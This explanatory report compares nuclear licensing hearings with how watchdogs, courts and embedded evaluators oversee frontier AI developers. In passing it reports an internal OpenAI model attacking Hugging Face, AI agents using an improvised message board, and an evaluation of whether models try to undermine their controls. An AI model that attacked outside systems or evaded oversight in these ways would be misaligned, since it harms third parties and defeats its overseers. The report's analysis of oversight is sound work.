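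The agency also takes enforcement action on its own initiative. According to Morgan Lewis, it issued 71 escalated enforcement actions, the category for its more serious cases, in 2025. Some of the failed petitions may have concerned problems that inspectors had already dealt with, and others may have been wrong. But when none of 38 petitions produced an order, a group has little reason to spend money on an expert.

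A petition can still draw attention to a problem. In 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, joined a citizen group in a petition about the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut. He objected that the company routinely moved all the reactor's fuel into the storage pool at once, which its licence did not allow. The NRC's inspector general investigated, and Time put the story on its cover in March 1996. Millstone 1 had shut down for refuelling in November 1995 and never restarted. Galatis knew the company's fuel-handling practices from working there, knowledge most petitioners would lack.

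### Whether hearings are worth the delay

The nuclear industry complains that contested hearings take years and cost millions but seldom change whether a plant is safe. NRC staff have already reviewed the design in far more detail than a citizen group could, and boards usually rule for the company. The NRC's schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, but it took substantially longer on average. Gayed reports that the new rule should cut the total annual cost of contested cases from $59.9 million to $46.5 million. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the proposal "a meaningful improvement".

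Seabrook in New Hampshire is the nuclear industry's best example. Its owners finished the reactor in 1986 but did not get a full-power licence until March 1990. Much of the dispute was about whether people on nearby beaches could escape in an emergency, and Massachusetts refused to take part in the planning. A finished reactor costs its owner interest even while idle, and Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988.

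Intervenors answer that their hearings cause few of the industry's delays. At Vogtle in Georgia, the NRC granted licences for two reactors in 2012, and the second began commercial operation in 2024, about seven years late, because of construction problems. Intervenors can also point out that much of the waiting came about because the NRC held the hearing after its staff had finished their review.

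Supporters of a legal right to challenge also have evidence of safety benefits. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the company's checks on its contractors' work, a problem raised by local groups including the Rockford League of Women Voters. The company carried out more inspections and presented the results at a further hearing, and the board authorised the licence that October. Before the extra inspections, nobody had good grounds for saying the work was sound, though a critic could call the nine months wasted because the inspections found the work acceptable.

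The industry's case is stronger about speed than about the value of objections. The NRC has described contested hearings as "integral" to its decisions on applications. Its new rule does not change the tests for standing and contentions, which suggests that the commission thinks it can save time without shutting people out. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, promised that the rule "preserves public participation", according to Newsroom America. Whether it does will depend largely on volunteers being able to meet the shorter deadlines.

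### Who enforces the AI laws

A watchdog can report a breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general, as the Midas Project did, but the law gives it no right to take part if the state sues. New York and the European Union also leave enforcement mainly to officials.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
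| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum European fine for a company of that size would be hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

SB 53 does let the whistleblowers it protects sue a company that punishes them, and a court can make the company pay their lawyers.

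The EU act gives civil society slightly more. Anyone can complain to a national authority if an AI *system*, such as software that screens job applicants, breaks the rules. Only businesses that build products on a general-purpose *model* have a formal right to complain to the Commission about it. A watchdog can send evidence to the Commission's AI Office, but has no right to a decision. Approved consumer organisations can also sue in national courts over breaches that harm consumers collectively. They would find it easier to show such harm from a misleading chatbot than from a model that a company uses only in-house.

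Officials have investigative powers that watchdogs lack. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their safety incidents and safeguards. Companies that receive such an order must comply or fight it in court. But the documents go to the government, and the watchdogs that raised the concerns may never see them.

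### Why a shared danger is hard to take to federal court

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to remedy it. These requirements come from the Constitution, so Congress can't waive them. Someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control would struggle to meet nearly all of them, because everyone else faces the same danger, nobody can say when it would happen, and an order against one developer might only help its competitors.

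Courts sometimes accept a small risk as an injury if the plaintiff can put a number on it. In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a federal rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Its expert estimated that the rule would give each person a lifetime chance of about 1 in 200,000 of getting nonfatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them could expect to get it, and the appeals court in Washington let the case proceed. Nobody has a comparable number for a particular AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed that there is about a 25 per cent chance of AI going very badly, but his figure covers the whole field.

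In 2008, the same court dismissed a case in which Public Citizen argued that a weak federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings would lead to more car accidents. The court decided that the group had not shown a large enough increase in its members' risk.

Groups could also once claim standing by arguing that the defendant's conduct had forced them to spend money, but the Supreme Court largely ruled this out in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion, and did not prescribe the abortion drug mifepristone, had challenged the government's decision to relax its rules on the drug. The associations said they had spent money on studies and on informing the public about its risks. The Court ruled unanimously that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by opposing the defendant's conduct. An AI watchdog that has spent its budget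 on testing and criticising models is in much the same position.

The NRC can hear people whom a federal court would turn away, because the constitutional limits on who can sue apply only to courts. It still chooses to mostly follow the courts' approach, though it is generous in presuming that neighbours of a nuclear site have standing. If Congress created a licensing agency for AI, it could let any qualified group take part in the agency's hearings, but a group without a concrete injury might still be unable to appeal to a court.

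People already harmed by AI are in a much better position to sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Hugging Face could probably also show an injury from the July attack, though it has so far cooperated with OpenAI on an account of what happened. By contrast, people who live near a nuclear reactor can object before an accident happens.

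### The suit to stop frontier development

The November lawsuit avoids the federal rules by using a state law in a state court. Public Citizen announced it on 12 November in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative (which campaigns for children's safety online) and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January.

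California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. It is unusually broad because a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another statute, often even one that gives private citizens no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general, but a group suing under the Unfair Competition Law would ask for an injunction, an order to stop, so a judge might allow a claim based on a breach of SB 53.

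The plaintiffs had no access to the companies' files, so they based much of the complaint on executives' public statements. The complaint by Platkin LLP begins with this year's escapes and break-ins and quotes Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei on the dangers of AI. It also cites Anthropic's stock market listing filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs argue that the companies don't understand their systems well enough to control them and have no realistic plan for preventing harm. The companies can hardly dispute that their executives said these things, but a judge will need evidence about particular practices before ordering anyone to stop.

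A private plaintiff must also show that it has "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. Until 2004 anyone could sue under the law on behalf of the public, and some lawyers abused this by sending small businesses demands for money over trivial breaches. That November, voters passed Proposition 64, which added the loss requirement.

A non-profit that has bought nothing from the defendants can still qualify. The California Medical Association sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy and helping doctors deal with it. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that staff time diverted from other work could count as lost money, provided the group had not spent it preparing the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court took a much stricter view of such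 spending in 2024. The AI companies can ask California's judges to reconsider, but state judges don't have to follow federal standing rules.

Each of the four plaintiffs would have to show such a loss of its own, but only one would need to succeed for the case to continue. Public Citizen works on subjects from drug prices to campaign finance, so it could point to staff who left other projects to deal with AI incidents. Heat Initiative was already campaigning against other technology companies, so it would need to connect its extra work to frontier models in particular. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI, so the companies can argue that it would have spent the money anyway. The Irreplaceable Education Fund would also need records showing what its staff would otherwise have done.

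Even if the plaintiffs meet this requirement, a California court can decline to hear a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require the court to make complicated economic policy or run an industry. Ordering a halt to frontier development would come closer to that than ordering a developer to publish a missing report. To order a halt, the judge would have to define an advanced model, decide what research could continue, and consider that the order would not bind competitors elsewhere.

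The companies' first responses are due in mid-December at the earliest. California gives defendants 30 days after they receive the complaint, and lawyers often agree to extensions. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the claim without a trial. They might also try to move the case to federal court, but they would then have to show that the plaintiffs had federal standing, which defendants usually dispute. Without standing, the federal judge would have to send the case back to state court.

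A public official could bring the same kind of claim without having lost anything. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used it to sue the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude images of real people, and several of the sites shut down. Persuading an official like Chiu to sue may be a watchdog's best chance of getting into court, though the official would probably ask for something narrower than an end to frontier development.

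### What a lawsuit can bring out

If the suit survives, its most useful result for watchdogs could be discovery. Because the claim is about whether the companies can control their models, the plaintiffs could request internal safety tests, incident records and messages between managers, and question witnesses before the trial. Discovery can start soon after the companies receive the complaint, although a judge may delay it until after ruling on the companies' first motions.

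Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows how much discovery can uncover. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the case showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies doing business with OpenAI. They also showed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after OpenAI's agreement with California. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The documents concern money because Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, and a different claim would have brought out different files.

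The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, alleging that it copied their articles without permission. Their experts have searched OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided, and no watchdog has been able to do the same. In November 2025 a judge also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, but another judge upheld the order in January 2026.

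A protective order usually bars the publishers from printing what they find in those conversations. The public sees the material only if someone uses it in open court and the judge does not seal it. A settlement can keep the rest private for good. A case of this size also costs millions of dollars, and the plaintiffs have to disclose their own records. The four non-profits have based their standing on lost money, so the companies can demand their accounts and ask their staff how they spent their time.

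### OpenAI's agreement with California

In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI in which he agreed, on certain conditions, not to use his power to object to its restructuring. OpenAI's non-profit foundation would keep control of the new company. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board could stop the release of a model, and the foundation had to give the committee enough staff and money to do its job. Few other documents give anyone outside a developer's management a say over whether it releases a model.

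Outsiders can easily check some of the conditions, such as the one OpenAI met by appointing Paul Christiano to the foundation's board. The committee is much harder to judge. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticises OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, and for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, doubted as early as November 2025 that a handful of part-time directors could do the committee's work. But without the committee's minutes, the coalition can't find out what the committee asked for or whether it ever tried to delay a model.

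Critics who believe that OpenAI has broken the agreement can tell the attorney general, as some did in a letter in May 2026, but they probably can't enforce the agreement themselves. Under California law, someone who did not sign a contract can enforce it only if the parties meant to benefit that person and a lawsuit by that person would fit the parties' purposes. The attorney general could argue that he signed the agreement for the public as a whole and kept enforcement for himself.

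Charity law offers another possibility. When a California charity misuses its assets, the attorney general or the charity's own directors and officers can sue. An outsider can also sue if the attorney general grants "relator" status, which is permission to bring a case on the state's behalf. A group that thinks the attorney general is too lenient with OpenAI would therefore have to ask the attorney general for permission to sue.

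## What happens when models are released faster than outsiders can review them?

Lawsuits and licensing hearings take months or longer, and a leading AI company may have replaced the disputed model by the time they end. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release in July 2026, then launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Outsiders who rate, test or challenge its models often publish their results after a newer model has gone on sale.

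### OpenAI's releases from June to November 2026

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners on 26 June. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the American government had requested this limited start after seeing the company's plans and what the models could do. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for the general release, on 9 July.

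| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What outsiders published |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Opened the GPT-5.6 preview and published a system card | |
| 9 July | Released GPT-5.6 generally, with a new card | |
| July | | The AI Safety Index, using evidence up to 3 June |
| August | Updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, with a further card | |
| 26 August | Published its report on the Hugging Face attack | METR's and Redwood Research's findings on the models' behaviour |
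| 3 September | Launched GPT-6 Astra | |
| 14 September | | The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53 |
| November | Launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |

GPT-5.6 was generally available for 56 days before Astra replaced it as OpenAI's newest main model. OpenAI released a successor to Astra within two to three months. The Midas Project's complaint, which Forlini reported, came only 11 days after Astra's launch, but 67 days after the general release of GPT-5.6 and 80 days after the preview.

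In June and July OpenAI published each card on the day it released the models, so watchdogs could not read a card before the first customers had access. The preview gave watchdogs 13 days to look for gaps in a card before the general release, but only OpenAI's partners could try the models during that time.

### Grades for models that already have successors

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades 23 days before the GPT-5.6 preview. By early December that evidence was six months old, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6, Astra and GPT-6.2.

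Some parts of a grade go out of date faster than others. A company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy usually change more slowly than its models, so a governance grade may hold up for a year. Safety benchmark scores apply to a particular model and can be out of date within weeks. Older scores still have some value, because companies commonly keep selling older models to businesses that have built products on them. A legal complaint stays relevant even longer. If OpenAI broke SB 53 in June by omitting an assessment, launching Astra in September did not undo the breach.

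A model can also change while its name stays the same. In August OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. A watchdog that had tested Sol in July would have had to repeat its tests to find out whether the results still held. It would also have needed to match OpenAI's settings. According to the update's card, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest "reasoning" setting, where the model works through a problem least before answering, because most people use the model that way. It ran the capability tests at the highest setting. These choices are sensible for estimating typical safety and maximum ability, but the tests don't show how safely the model behaves when it reasons at length.

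### What a short test can miss

An evaluator with early access first has to connect the model to the tools and simulated computers used in the tests. The evaluator then runs each task several times, reads the transcripts to see whether the model cheated or misunderstood, and tries different prompts to find the best the model can do. An odd result may call for a new test. If the company launches the model before this work is finished, the evaluator can only report early scores and warn that the model may be more capable than they suggest.

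In April 2025, METR warned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would raise its scores. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. But automation helps more with running existing tests than with finding dangers nobody has thought to look for.

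The GPT-4 testers needed two months, slightly longer than the gap between GPT-5.6 and Astra. If outsiders had begun testing GPT-5.6 on 9 July and taken as long, they would have found the problem just after Astra went on sale. OpenAI's own staff started earlier. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes the company as saying it spent "multiple weeks finding weaknesses" and strengthening the safeguards before the preview.

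SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators, but does not expressly require them to disclose how many days the evaluators had. Both the time allowed and the version tested affect how much weight readers can give to an evaluator's finding of no serious problems. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on checkpoints, versions saved during training, instead of the final model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were basically identical to what it launched, but outsiders had no way to confirm this.

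### Rules that change between reviews

The companies also revise the safety frameworks that watchdogs hold them to. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its binding pledge to pause. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. Anyone who had studied both companies' rules in January had to study them again before reading the GPT-5.6 cards in June.

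Two AI policy writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Their prediction fits Anthropic's pause pledge better than OpenAI's new framework, which added risk tiers for loss of control. A revision can therefore make the rules stricter, though OpenAI then released three models without publishing their tiers.

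SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and explain a material change to its framework. A company could revise its framework, release a model under the new version and publish the revision a few weeks later without missing that deadline. A watchdog that checked the model before then would be using an outdated version of the framework.

### Models at work before anyone publishes

Even instant reviews of released models would miss what happens when a company uses a model internally. An OpenAI agent left the first message on the agents' improvised message board on 12 May. On 21 July, 70 days later, OpenAI told the public about its models' attack on Hugging Face.

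OpenAI published both GPT-5.6 system cards during those ten weeks. But system cards accompany products, and neither card covered the internal research model that caused most of the damage. To catch such a problem, outsiders would have to start reviewing a model when the company begins using it, long before it is announced. Even the summaries that California receives every three months could have omitted the episode if it fell between two of them.

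### Google's week without a model card

Google began selling an upgraded version of its Deep Think reasoning mode on 12 February 2026, and released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card a week later. If the Midas Project is right that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, customers spent that week using an unannounced frontier model with no published model card, while Google referred critics to its evaluations of the previous model.

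Later evidence mostly supports the Midas Project. The upgraded Deep Think had scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, far above Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent without Deep Think, so a change of model would explain most of the jump. When Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, it also called the model the upgraded "core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results.

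In its second reply to the Midas Project, Google said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" before the launch. If that is right, Google tested the upgrade but published the results late, which is a much smaller fault than skipping the tests. It may even have kept its promise, since the passage of its framework that Gallagher quotes is about carrying out evaluations and sets no date for publishing them. But during that week, outsiders could not tell whether Google had skipped the tests or just not yet published the results.

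### The NRC's new timetable

Nuclear hearings are slow by comparison, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has just sped them up with a new rule on contested hearings. The NRC published the rule on 3 November 2026, and it applies to cases announced from 3 December. Each hearing notice must include a target date for finishing the case, according to Newsroom America. Gayed lists the targets, which are counted from the date of the notice.

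| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Time for the board's decision | Target for the whole hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor without an approved design | 60 days | 135 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 110 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Small increases in a plant's power | 30 days | Shorter | 147 to 162 days |

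In a Standard case, a group has 60 days to submit its objections. Over about the next 67 days, the company and the NRC staff respond, the group replies, and the board decides whether to admit any objection. The remaining 135 days are for the hearing and the decision. Gayed reports that most proceedings should last 11 to 13.5 months, which is longer than any of the targets. Much of the difference is probably due to the March proposal allowing time for a second hearing on objections that arise later in the review.

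The hearing must begin immediately after the board admits an objection, unless the NRC staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask for a ruling without a hearing. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said a hearing could start "within a matter of weeks". Boards can extend their deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances".

The NRC received 33 separate comments on the March proposal and softened it in several places. It dropped a plan to decide on standing separately from the objections. Under that plan, as the law firm Pillsbury describes it, a group in a complex case would have filed its objections on day 60 and might have learned on day 67 that it had no standing, in which case the board would have ignored the objections.

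The NRC also dropped its plan to make petitioners supply more evidence at the start, and added 10 to 20 days to several decision deadlines. The nuclear industry's lawyers had disliked parts of the proposal too. Pillsbury (2026) warned the NRC that arguing the evidence so early might be unworkable in the time allowed and could waste applicants' money on objections that the board later rejected.

### Arguments over the faster hearings

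The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued in March that it had little choice, because in most cases its old hearing schedule would have exceeded the limits in a presidential order, which are 18 months for a new reactor and a year for keeping an existing one running. It also expects many more applications. Orrick complains that the old procedure sometimes led to long litigation over issues that had little to do with safety or the environment. Morgan Lewis expects the parties to work harder at the start in return for "greater schedule certainty".

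An early hearing can also help an intervenor. Design changes are cheaper before a company has spent years on the work, so a sound objection may achieve more in the first few months. The proposal's fixed schedule might even have suited a small group, which cannot keep an expert available indefinitely.

But the group now has to prepare its case faster. With 18 months for the whole decision, a hearing could end on day 262, well before the staff publish their safety findings. To respond to those findings, the group would then have to justify a late objection and pay for more expert work.

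The shorter deadlines may also fall in clusters. Gayed reports that the NRC expects 31 applications by 2032 to raise the power of existing reactors, and that 12 of them will come from one company, Constellation. Seven of those 12 are for small increases based on more precise measurement of the reactor's power, and these applications belong on the Expedited track. Outsiders have seldom challenged such changes, and a 30-day limit makes challenges even less likely.

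The NRC said in March that its changes would maintain "fairness for all parties". The final rule requires less of small groups than the proposal did, mainly because they do not have to submit extra evidence with their first filing. It will become clearer whether 30 or 45 days is enough for volunteers when the first cases under the rule reach a board in 2027.

### A nuclear hearing on OpenAI's calendar

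If the NRC had announced a Standard case under the new timetable on 26 June, the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the target date would be 15 March 2027. By 5 December, 100 days before that date, OpenAI had made four more releases: the general version of GPT-5.6, the August update, Astra and GPT-6.2. A stricter count would include only Astra and GPT-6.2, since the other two belong to the same family as the preview.

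An Expedited case announced on 26 June could have lasted until 5 December, so even the NRC's fastest track could outlast two generations of OpenAI's models. A delay of 262 days matters much less for a reactor, because it is less than 2 per cent of the 40 years that an initial operating licence can run. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest generally available model for about a fifth of those 262 days.

A licensing law for AI would change this schedule, because OpenAI could not launch Astra while a hearing on it was still going on. The company would probably release fewer models, each with bigger changes, which supporters of a slowdown would welcome. Opponents could point out that customers would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes, and that competitors in other countries might not delay their own releases.

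### What outsiders could review instead

Without such a law, watchdogs need methods that keep up with releases. The cheapest is to track documents automatically. The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists a change to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 20 August and rates it minor because only the links to other announcements had changed. A ConductAtlas (2026) entry comparing two earlier versions of the card dates the card's last substantive change to 24 April. A watchdog with a tracker like this does not have to reread the card every week.

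A tracker that detects only changes would not have flagged the lack of a section on loss of control in OpenAI's cards, because they never had one. A watchdog would also need a checklist based on the company's framework, which software could apply to each new card within minutes. Such a check could have alerted the Midas Project on 26 June, 80 days before its complaint, that the assessment was missing. The group would still have needed time to read the documents properly, since the software might miss an assessment under a different heading.

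Outsiders could also run the same tests on a public model every week, which could catch an unannounced update or a safeguard that has stopped working. But developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores less meaningful. Repeated testing is also expensive for agents that work for hours, and outsiders can't test a model that the company uses only in-house. Evaluators embedded at the company might be able to monitor such a model continuously.

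Reviewers could also save time by reusing earlier findings, as nuclear regulators do. The NRC can approve a standard reactor design once, and later applicants can refer to it without reopening the questions it settled. Google made a similar argument when it said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the upgraded Deep Think. The argument works only if the underlying model is the same, and later evidence suggests it was not. Even a modest update can give a model new abilities, so a reviewer would have to check what had changed before relying on old results.

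Reviewing a company's procedures probably suits AI better than a full public review of every model. Reviewers can examine how a company responds to alarms, who can delay a launch and how much time testers get, and these questions apply to one model after another. OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June were largely a failure to pass on alarms and act on them. A review of how the company handled alarms might have found that weakness before the attack, whichever model was running. A model much more capable than its predecessors would still need thorough testing itself.

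Reviewing procedures is only useful if the standard is demanding, however, and Gallagher considers Anthropic's legal compliance framework too easy to satisfy. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53 for leaving the details to developers, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best rules. Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write technical standards, but wants someone other than the companies to write them.

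In American accounting, an independent board of specialists writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to meet them. These bodies could update their methods as the models change, without waiting for a new law. No such bodies exist yet, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for independent checks.

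## Can evaluators working inside the companies do what public watchdogs cannot?

Until recently, outside experts who wanted to examine a frontier model usually had to test it briefly before its release, on the developer's terms. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few organisations work inside their offices with access to internal records. These embedded evaluators can see things that public watchdogs can't, but the companies choose them and can decide not to invite them back.

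### Outside testing in 2024 and 2025

In a survey for AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman found from public evidence that METR was not routinely testing models before their release, though many people in AI safety assumed in 2024 that it was. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The only developer he found that had recently given evaluators a model in advance was Google DeepMind. It had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the British government's AI Safety Institute, but left the safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning.

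Several companies invited outsiders to "red-team" their models, which Stein-Perlman considered a poor substitute for testing by an evaluation team. A red-teamer, typically an expert in a subject such as biology, might spend about 10 hours trying to get dangerous answers, while an evaluation team brings tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. He wanted evaluators to have deeper access than customers, because if evaluators can't get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards off, customers probably can't get it with the safeguards on.

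Outside testing had grown by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute tabulated who had tested the main developers' models.

| Model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Versions from before the release | Not given |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research and government institutes | A version without refusals or filters | Two to three weeks |
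| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Not named | The model with filters off | Three to five weeks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not named | A version without refusals or filters | More than five weeks |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | An academy under a Chinese ministry | A version without refusals or filters | Not given |

The institute found no information about outside tests of the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Google's testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. OpenAI's testers finished after the company had put GPT-5 into broad internal use.

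The testers also needed written approval before publishing anything, according to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contract terms and any output from an unreleased model were confidential. Once a model was public, testers could repeat their tests on the released version and publish without approval. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

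METR also started to review the companies' own arguments about risk. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR read internal documents, put written questions to the company and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company received a private report and decided which confidential details METR could publish.

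### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for placing evaluators inside the companies. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

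Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require narrow redactions. The company argues that some safety evidence would help criminals or competitors if published, so evaluators should read it and publish their reasoning.

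Two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients, which is hard to reconcile with that standard.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a separate task:

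- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

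Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only in-house, along with selected tests and many transcripts. They can request more, and will publish what they requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

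OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about the internal-only models, though the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation will receive the full report. So if Transluce found a serious fault in a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored an alarm, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence to report this, though it could reveal that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. By contrast, the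 Atomic Energy Commission's dissenting specialists testified publicly under oath in the 1972 cooling hearings.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff |
| Payment | METR relies on donations | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators write their own reports, which OpenAI reviews first |
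| Redaction | Narrow redactions of sensitive material | Confidential information |
| Delay | Time for Anthropic to review the report | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | The pilots run for a fixed period, and OpenAI decides whether to extend them |

Critics complained that OpenAI had offered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Staff may be even warier after OpenAI fired the three safety researchers in October.

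OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is well worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

### What the evaluators have found so far

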